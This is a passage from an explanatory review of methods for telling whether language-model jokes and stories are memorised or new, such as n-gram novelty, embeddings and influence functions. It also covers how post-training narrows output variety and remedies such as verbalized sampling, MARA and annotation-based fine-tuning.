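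This kind of search can't settle where ChatGPT got its jokes, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data. A search of Olmo's data might show that the slide joke was on the web early enough, but not that ChatGPT learned it from there.

### Counting new phrases

A researcher can measure how much of a text is absent from a large collection instead of looking for one source. An n-gram novelty curve shows, for each length n, the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the collection. The curve normally rises with n because very short n-grams nearly always occur in the collection and very long ones usually don't.

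For a small example, suppose the collection contains only the chicken joke, the watch joke and the joke about liquid assets. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the two altered jokes have these curves:

| Length of n-gram | New in the duck joke | New in the joke about money and time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 8% | 0% |
| 3 words | 27% | 0% |
| 5 words | 44% | 0% |
| 8 words | 67% | 0% |
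| 9 words | 80% | 13% |
| 10 words | 100% | 29% |

The duck joke looks much newer, but its only new word doesn't affect the pun. The joke about money and time is made entirely of overlapping pieces of two other jokes, so it contains no new run of eight words or fewer. Unlike the duck joke, though, it has changed in meaning, if only because it no longer makes sense.

A curve is hard to interpret without comparing it to one for human text of the same kind. If 60 per cent of the five-word runs in a model's story are new, that could be high or low depending on the percentage in people's stories. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found fewer unique n-grams in models' creative writing than in people's. It also found that texts with original ideas, such as research proposals, don't necessarily contain many unique n-grams, because a new idea can be expressed in ordinary phrases.

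*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, a score meant to measure a text's originality without relying on subjective human ratings. It compares the text with a very large collection of web text, and the score is higher when the two share fewer fragments.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether n-gram novelty agrees with expert judgement. Twenty-six professional writers read 50 passages of fiction from the New Yorker and passages on the same subjects by language models, mainly two generations of OLMo. They gave 8,618 ratings of short expressions in the passages. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense by itself, fit its context and seem novel to the reader.

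The researchers measured n-gram novelty with infini-gram, which estimates how predictable each word is. For each word, it finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the collection, then counts which words follow that stretch there. Suppose "to get to the other" occurs 1,000 times and "slide" follows it five times. With only those words as context, "slide" has a probability of 0.5 per cent and looks novel. If the collection also contains the longer context "cross the playground to get to the other", followed by "slide" every time, the probability is 100 per cent.

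A rise of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. Yet even in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, about 91 per cent of ratings didn't qualify as creative. Creative ratings were rare overall, because writers called an expression novel in only 7 per cent of all ratings. The measure finds creative phrases more often than chance would, but it is far too unreliable to judge a single phrase.

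N-gram novelty can both underestimate and overestimate creativity. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists of very common words. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which scored high for n-gram novelty but didn't fit its context.

Comparing a model's novelty score with a human baseline can also mislead, because the same score can reflect invention in a person's story and a mistake in a model's. In the New Yorker passages, the more unusual expressions fitted their context as well as the others did, but in the OLMo passages they fitted less well, and the effect was larger for the newer model.

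Saakyan and colleagues then compared the Creativity Index with GPT-5's count of novel expressions. Both predicted which of two passages expert writers would prefer. GPT-5's count did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Preference isn't the same as originality, so neither result shows that a passage wasn't copied.

### Finding the nearest text by meaning

An embedding search can find a source that shares the meaning of an output but not its wording. The researcher converts the output and every text in a collection into embeddings, then looks for the text closest to the output. This gives a candidate source and a similarity score, and the researcher has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

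Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorised examples that embeddings find. They chose their similarity threshold by hand, reading randomly selected pairs at different scores and settling on 0.95, where they thought any reasonable reader would agree that the texts matched. *HumorPlanSearch* (2025) describes a joke generator that uses a threshold of 0.75 to remove jokes too similar to earlier ones. This removed 18 per cent of jokes on average. The two thresholds aren't comparable because the systems have different purposes and use different embedding models.

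A researcher could choose a threshold more objectively by scoring texts that can't be copies, such as jokes people wrote after the training data ended, and setting the threshold above nearly all of those scores. This comparison is necessary because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas often score about 0.7. It would still leave some errors, because people writing new jokes also reuse old ones.

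Embeddings would probably put the duck joke very close to the chicken joke, which is useful for finding the duck joke's source. They would probably also put the joke about money and time close to the two jokes it likely came from, even though its pun no longer works.

### Comparing models trained with and without a text

Someone who can see a model's probabilities can ask whether a text is suspiciously easy for it to predict. Xiong and colleagues describe several such tests. The simplest uses the probability alone, but a simple text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. One correction compares the probability with how well ordinary file-compression software can shrink the text, since predictable text compresses well. Another subtracts the score of a reference model:

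$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{with}}(x)-\log p_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Here x is the text, the first probability comes from the model under test, and the second comes from a model that didn't train on the text. (This "reference model" need not be the model that any preference tuning started from.) A large positive score means the text is much more probable under the first model. The definition of counterfactual memorisation uses the same comparison between models trained with and without the text.

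It is hard to decide what the second model's training data must leave out. Suppose a model has trained on the chicken joke but not on the duck joke. It gives the slide punch line a probability of 90 per cent after the chicken question and 80 per cent after the duck question. A second model, trained on neither joke, gives the punch line 0.3 per cent both times. The scores are 5.7 and 5.6, so the test would flag both jokes, although the first model never trained on the duck joke. If the second model had also trained on the chicken joke, the duck joke's score would be close to zero.

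*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), tested how much this matters. (This is not the Liu who worked on infini-gram and OLMoTrace.) The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the passages for which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

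When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of them word for word. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. They checked a random sample of the passages the models could still complete and found near-duplicates in the training data every time. After the strictest deletion, the passages the models could still complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

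The 40 per cent figure probably doesn't apply directly to jokes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text, which exists in many slightly different versions. Jokes also exist in slightly different versions, but not necessarily as many.

In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can memorise a text without seeing any long passage of it intact. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent post of about 1,000 characters, replacing around half the tokens in each copy at random. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word. A search of the fine-tuning data for any long phrase from the post would have found nothing, even though the model's output was copied.

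Those copies were artificial, and the researchers didn't find an equally extreme case in ordinary web text. But the principle applies to a joke that circulates in many wordings. A model could combine them into a version that appears nowhere in its training data, so a search for that version would find no match and the joke would look new.

### Estimating which training examples mattered

Influence functions try to answer the causal question without retraining a model for every example. They need the model's weights and its training data, and they give each training example a score. The score estimates how much worse the model would predict a particular output if that example had been missing. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

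$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output, and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Each gradient (∇) shows how the loss on one text changes as the model's parameters, θ, change. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the example also helps the model predict the output. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. Dividing by it gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

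For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the output's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (1, 0) and example B's is (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A and B both score 1. If the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, A's score falls to 0.25 and B's stays at 1.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. The full Hessian is also too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares only the gradients, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for each layer.

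The researchers tested the results by controlling what their models could learn. For one grammatical feature, they trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentences that used a word such as "himself" as in "The boy hurt himself," to confirm that the model learned the feature from those sentences. They then checked whether the methods gave those sentences high scores. They did the same with other constructions and with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, using models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

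On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the feature or fact in question. The highest-scoring examples for the slide joke might therefore be other riddles, or stories about playgrounds. Sindlinger and colleagues partly address this by scoring two nearly identical texts and subtracting one score from the other. For the joke, a researcher could subtract an example's influence on "the other side" from its influence on "the other slide", which should remove most of what the two endings have in common.

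Famous jokes pose the same problem here as for counterfactual memorisation. Removing one of many copies changes almost nothing, so every copy could have a low score. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of estimate can miss the effect of a group.

Checking the scores also takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to test its results by retraining, or about eight months on a single GPU. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim, and that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete picture of what influenced an output.

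### Same words, same pun or same template

The researcher has to decide what has to match before any of the methods can show whether the ChatGPT jokes are copied or new. The table is based on the assumptions that the chicken and watch jokes are older than the model, as Jentzsch and Kersting believe, and that the two altered versions are new.

| Joke | Same words | Same pun | Same template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
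| Chicken and slide | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Duck and slide | New | Copied | Copied |
| Watch and time | Copied | Copied | Copied |
| Money and time | New as a whole | Pun lost | Copied |

The template is too loose a standard to separate models from people. The slide joke is itself a variation on the old joke about the chicken and the road, so even the first person's telling of it would count as a copy. If sharing the question-and-answer format were enough, all but one of ChatGPT's 1,008 jokes would be copies, and so would most human riddles. Matching the exact words is too strict, because the duck joke would count as new when only one noun differs. The pun is the most sensible standard for these jokes, although a program can't easily check it.

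By that standard the duck joke is a copy, but ChatGPT needn't have memorised it. The table and its source contain 34 jokes about an animal crossing a playground to reach a slide, of which 33 begin with a chicken and one with a duck. A model that picks each word at random will occasionally pick "duck" where it usually picks "chicken", and the rest of the joke can then continue as before. ChatGPT could also have learned the duck joke from a rare web page, and we can't tell which happened from one telling.

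The joke about money and time could have arisen in a similar way. The two jokes it probably combines both contain the words "in the blender? He wanted to make", but one continues with "liquid assets" and the other with "time fly". A model could switch from one joke to the other at that point by drawing a different word. ChatGPT told the version with liquid assets six times and the broken one twice, so if those were the only endings, it switched in about a quarter of the jokes that began with money in a blender. The probabilities of "liquid" and "time" after "He wanted to make" would show whether this explanation is right, but the public ChatGPT website didn't provide them.

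## Is the variety lost or only hidden?

In 2023, ChatGPT kept telling the same 25 jokes. Post-training may have erased other jokes from the model's weights, or it may only have made them very unlikely to follow an ordinary request. Changing the request or the sampling settings is a useful test because it doesn't change the weights. If a new wording produces good jokes that the model never tells otherwise, training had only hidden them. Retraining is a weaker test, because a model that becomes more varied may have learned something new.

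### Temperature and instructions to avoid clichés

In their June 2026 study of stories, D K and Hatzel tried several common remedies, and none helped much. In one test, they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1 and top-p from 0.85 to 1 for three training stages of Olmo 3. A small judge model, which agreed with people 77 per cent of the time, decided which of two stories was closer to a third.

Top-p had no consistent effect, and temperature clearly affected only the model whose training had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. The judge matched that model's stories with other stories by the same model 99.2 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and 76.9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. The match rates for the preference-tuned versions hardly changed with temperature.

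The experiment didn't go above a temperature of 1, so it can't show what a high temperature would do. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the theory of typicality bias, went up to 1.4 when they had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems. Variety generally rose with temperature while quality fell. They measured variety with embeddings, which may respond to a change of imagery even when a story's plot stays the same.

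D K and Hatzel also had models take turns writing a story for the same prompt. Each model was given all the earlier model-written stories, including those by other models, and was told to make its own as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories were still much more similar to one another than to people's stories.

A general instruction to avoid clichés may have no effect. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid clichéd character names, and repetition rose in 13 of them, although the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names worked better. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7 per cent to under 2, but some models replaced their stock names with new ones. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which seldom named its characters before the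 ban, named 78 of them Zorvath.

### Asking for five jokes with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". The model writes these probabilities as text, and they needn't match the ones the software uses to draw tokens.

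They tested the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For each creative prompt, such as a request for a joke about an octopus, they collected 30 answers in each of several ways. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer per conversation | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
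| One answer, then "another" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Compared with asking for one answer, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 times as much variety for stories, 1.9 times for poems and 2.1 times for jokes. For jokes, nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added the rest. For stories, the probabilities accounted for about two-fifths of the gain.

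People noticed the difference too. Thirty raters for each kind of text scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes averaged 1.83 with single requests, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list. For stories, a plain list barely changed the score (2.74 to 2.76), but verbalized sampling raised it to 3.06. Poems averaged 1.90 with single requests, 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

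Zhang and colleagues explain the method by imagining a model that has only one reply to any prompt. It would tell the same joke whenever a user asked for one, but if the user asked for five, its one reply would have to be a list of five different jokes. If the user also asked for probabilities, the reply could show how common each answer was in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues tested the last step by asking models to name US states and comparing the results with how often each state appears in a large web collection. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.54 with single requests, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it fell from 0.76 to 0.15. The stated probabilities evidently contain information about frequency, but the test covers only 50 states, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

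The most striking figure reported for verbalized sampling is that it recovers 66.8 per cent of a base model's diversity. The figure comes from a single model family, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 22.5, and after DPO the score for single requests was 5.3. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15, two-thirds of the base model's score. Since the trained model still had nearly a quarter of the base model's diversity on single requests, the method recovered about 56 per cent of what training had removed.

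Longer lists of answers were more varied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated them lower in quality. The basic method lowered quality more in small models than in large ones, and large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as small ones. Asking the model to think step by step before listing its answers increased variety further and avoided the loss of quality in large models. Each request takes longer and costs more, because the model writes five answers when the user may need only one.

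### Can prompting repair the loss?

These results seem to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. But the only inference-time change they report testing was making the reasoning models answer without reasoning first, which doesn't rule out other prompts restoring diversity.

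The two studies measure different distributions. Karouzos and colleagues measured responses to requests for a single answer, while verbalized sampling requests several answers together, so the earlier ones can influence those that follow. A model could give the same joke every time someone asks for one and still be able to produce many others.

The model could also give the same five jokes every time someone asks for five. The 30 answers in a test would then be five jokes told six times each. Of the 435 pairs, 75 would be identical and 360, or 83 per cent, would be different. The average embedding distance would be high even though the model had only five jokes. This would show that four more jokes had survived training, but not that the base model's full range had.

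In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues compared base and chat models more directly. They used Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had another model label each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. The variety of the stories increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in chat models. Asking a chat model for several different stories in one conversation increased their variety, but they were still less varied than the base models' stories.

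The claim by Karouzos and colleagues is therefore too strong. Prompting can recover much of the variety, at least in large models, but no prompt in these studies recovered all of it. Some of the remaining gap may not be worth closing, because many of the base models' answers are poor or off topic.

### When a model can no longer follow the request

Prompting works only if the model can still do what the prompt asks, and training can damage that ability too. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using questions about cultural values. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the group and one that favours the individual. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side.

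With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. At first they could still take the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, but they became less able to as training continued. Llama trained with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini trained with DPO showed the same pattern, and a weaker KL penalty worsened the decline.

A model might fail to express a requested view because it can't tell which answer fits that view, or because it can tell but doesn't follow the instruction. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the answer that expressed a given view. The models also failed this test on most of the questions where steering had failed, so the first cause was much more common than the second.

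Even then, the ability may not have been completely lost. Some models that always chose the trained side in multiple-choice questions could still argue for the other side in their own words, though further training weakened this too. Fine-tuning the models only to recognise which answer fits which view restored much of their ability to follow instructions and mostly left their usual preference unchanged. This fine-tuning may have uncovered an ability that was still there or taught it again.

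The experiments tested values, not humour, and used deliberately one-sided training, whereas commercial post-training mixes many goals. If the same thing happens with jokes, a model trained heavily on familiar ones might eventually be unable to tell which joke is the obvious one, and the instruction "avoid the obvious joke" would stop working.

### Giving every good answer the same chance

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that training no longer favours the answers that were already common. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds two steps to ordinary reinforcement learning. The first finds the answers in each batch that score above a threshold, τ, and picks as an anchor, z, the one to which the reference model gives the highest probability. The second replaces the reward of every good answer y with

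$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With the new reward, a good answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar R(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{R(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every good answer ends up equally likely. The bonus required can be small. If the reference model tells the scarecrow joke 10 per cent of the time and a fresh joke 0.1 per cent of the time, the fresh joke needs an extra reward of beta times the natural logarithm of 100 to match the scarecrow joke's probability, which is 0.0046 points at a beta of 0.001.

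In the experiment where a model had to produce a 1 or a 2 at random, models given ordinary training nearly always settled on one number, while many of those trained with MARA produced both about equally often.

The results for creative questions were less clear. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the number of distinct answers at about 3.9, slightly below the starting model's 4.01. MARA's two versions, which use opposite directions of the KL penalty, reached 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Variety of wording also rose. But the embedding measure of diversity fell from 0.220 before training to 0.186 and 0.193, no better than with ordinary training.

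One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probability of complete texts, not of the ideas in them. A joke that works in a hundred wordings therefore gets a hundred times the probability of a joke that works in only one. An odd wording of the scarecrow joke also gets a bonus, just as a new joke does.

MARA caused little measurable loss of quality. A second reward model, not used in training, gave its answers average scores of 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for ordinary training. But because MARA makes all answers above the threshold equally likely, an excellent joke loses its advantage over one that is just good enough.

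GX-Chen and colleagues also used MARA to design drug molecules. In one task, it found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but again there were apparently no more kinds of answer. MARA found 59 structurally distinct groups and the standard method found 67, although this varied a good deal between runs.

### Rewarding answers for being different

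*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that directly rewards difference in meaning. During training, one model answers each request six times, each time with a different role number in a short instruction such as "You are role 3". Each answer is rewarded for quality and can earn a second reward for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. It gets the second reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to develop the differences between them during training.

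The title comes from a test in which Qwen3-8B named a shade of blue 100 times. The original model gave 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. On a set of open-ended requests held back from training, the embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The original model gave much less variety than the trained one, even with role numbers added to its prompts. The original model must already have known many of the extra answers, so the training probably made existing knowledge easier to reach.

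Training had mixed effects on quality. Without reasoning, the model's average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent after training, and its answers on NoveltyBench became better and more varied. Quality fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas, and variety hardly increased on one of them.

With reasoning switched on, the embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. On the open-ended requests the distance reached 0.91, which means answers to the same request had almost nothing in common. It is hard to know whether that is an improvement, because the researchers measured quality with the seven general tests and didn't grade these answers.

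### Keeping the choice of subject out of fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss. A fine-tuning example teaches a model how to write a good story, but also what stories are about. The researchers separate the two by adding a short annotation before every pretraining document, with details such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. The model learns to write an annotation first and then a text that fits it.

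The fine-tuning examples have annotations too, but the training skips those tokens and rewards only the answer that follows. The goal is a model that chooses subjects as it did after pretraining and writes about them as it learned to in fine-tuning:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Here x is the request, z is an annotation and y is the answer. R comes from pretraining and Q from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning contains mostly lighthouse stories, the model should learn their style without setting every story in a lighthouse.

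On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 per cent of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better balance of variety and quality than with ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data before training begins, so the method can't repair an existing chat model. It also addresses only supervised fine-tuning, and later preference tuning could still narrow the range.

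### Fine-tuning on what people write

Fine-tuning on answers from many people can make a chat model more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured this with a collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's answers match divided by the chance that two answers from people match. A ratio of 2 means that the model's answers match twice as often as people's do.

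The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey data, the ratios for all four came close to 1.

They then tested computer programs, using the average similarity between two programs instead of exact matches. The four models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were less varied than people and others were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved both groups towards 1. Mode collapse is therefore not universal among chat models. Some of the extra variety could come from mistakes, though, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

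The researchers also explain why a model can err in either direction. Random differences between training runs add repetition on average, but a consistent error can add or remove it, depending on which answers it favours. They prove that the error shrinks as the model gets closer to the human distribution. If C is the chance of a match,

$$\left|C_{\text{people}}-C_{\text{model}}\right|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

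Suppose two people tell the same joke 8 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence between people's jokes and the model's is 0.01. Two of the model's jokes can then match at most 18 per cent of the time. The limit is much less useful for long answers, because the divergence adds up across tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 30-token joke would have a total divergence of 0.3, and the model could repeat itself more than 60 per cent of the time without exceeding the limit.

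A model that copies people's variety will also copy their habits. People often retell jokes they have heard, so a well-calibrated model would too, although this study did not test jokes or stories.

### New jokes or a longer list of old ones?

Most of these studies measure how different a model's answers are from one another, not whether the answers already existed. NoveltyBench does the same, despite its name. Five different coffee jokes count as varied even if all five are old. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, verbalized sampling replaces five copies of one coffee joke with five different jokes. One of them is that sad coffee is called "depresso", a pun much older than these models.

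Verbalized sampling aims to recover the range of answers a model learned in pretraining. The jokes in pretraining data have already been published, so the theory behind the method implies that it will probably produce old jokes. If it worked perfectly, a model that repeats one old joke might instead tell hundreds of different old jokes.

The role-based training in *Forty Shades of Blue* has a similar limit. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model named six different real books. Four have "night" in the title, including *The Night Circus* and *The Midnight Library*, so the training may have introduced a new repeated pattern along with the variety.

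Studies that measure only novelty have found conflicting effects of post-training. D K and Hatzel cite one study using the Creativity Index in which alignment training made models' writing considerably less original. They cite another, by Padmakumar and colleagues, in which post-training raised novelty above the average for people. Both studies counted phrases that don't appear in existing text, and such counts are an unreliable guide to new ideas.

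Mozo Quesada and colleagues come closest to measuring diversity and novelty together, although they studied names. They counted repeats and checked whether each name appeared in official lists of real first names. They also developed speculative naming, in which a model writes a story with blanks for the names and then uses verbalized sampling to propose five sets of names. A program chooses a set and rejects names that the model has used too often.

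| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Real names, English | Real names, German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 7.3% | 52.2% | 42.7% |
| Ban on the 20 most frequent names | 1.6% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Speculative naming | 0.4% | 43.7% | 41.9% |

The ban reduced repetition largely by making models invent names. Speculative naming reduced it further, with about as many real names as before in German and somewhat fewer in English. The models had evidently learned many more names than they normally used. Speculative naming needs 3.3 times as many tokens, and readers in a small blind test had no significant preference between the new stories and the originals. Similarity between whole stories hardly changed, so the plot can stay the same even when the hero's name is new.

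Even this check doesn't quite measure originality. Elara is rare in the official lists but is one of the most overused names in models' fiction, while a rare real name might surprise every reader. A comparable test for jokes would group the answers by pun, before and after a remedy, and look for an earlier source for each pun. If the number of puns rose from one to five and all five had earlier sources, the remedy would have recovered old jokes that the model still retained.
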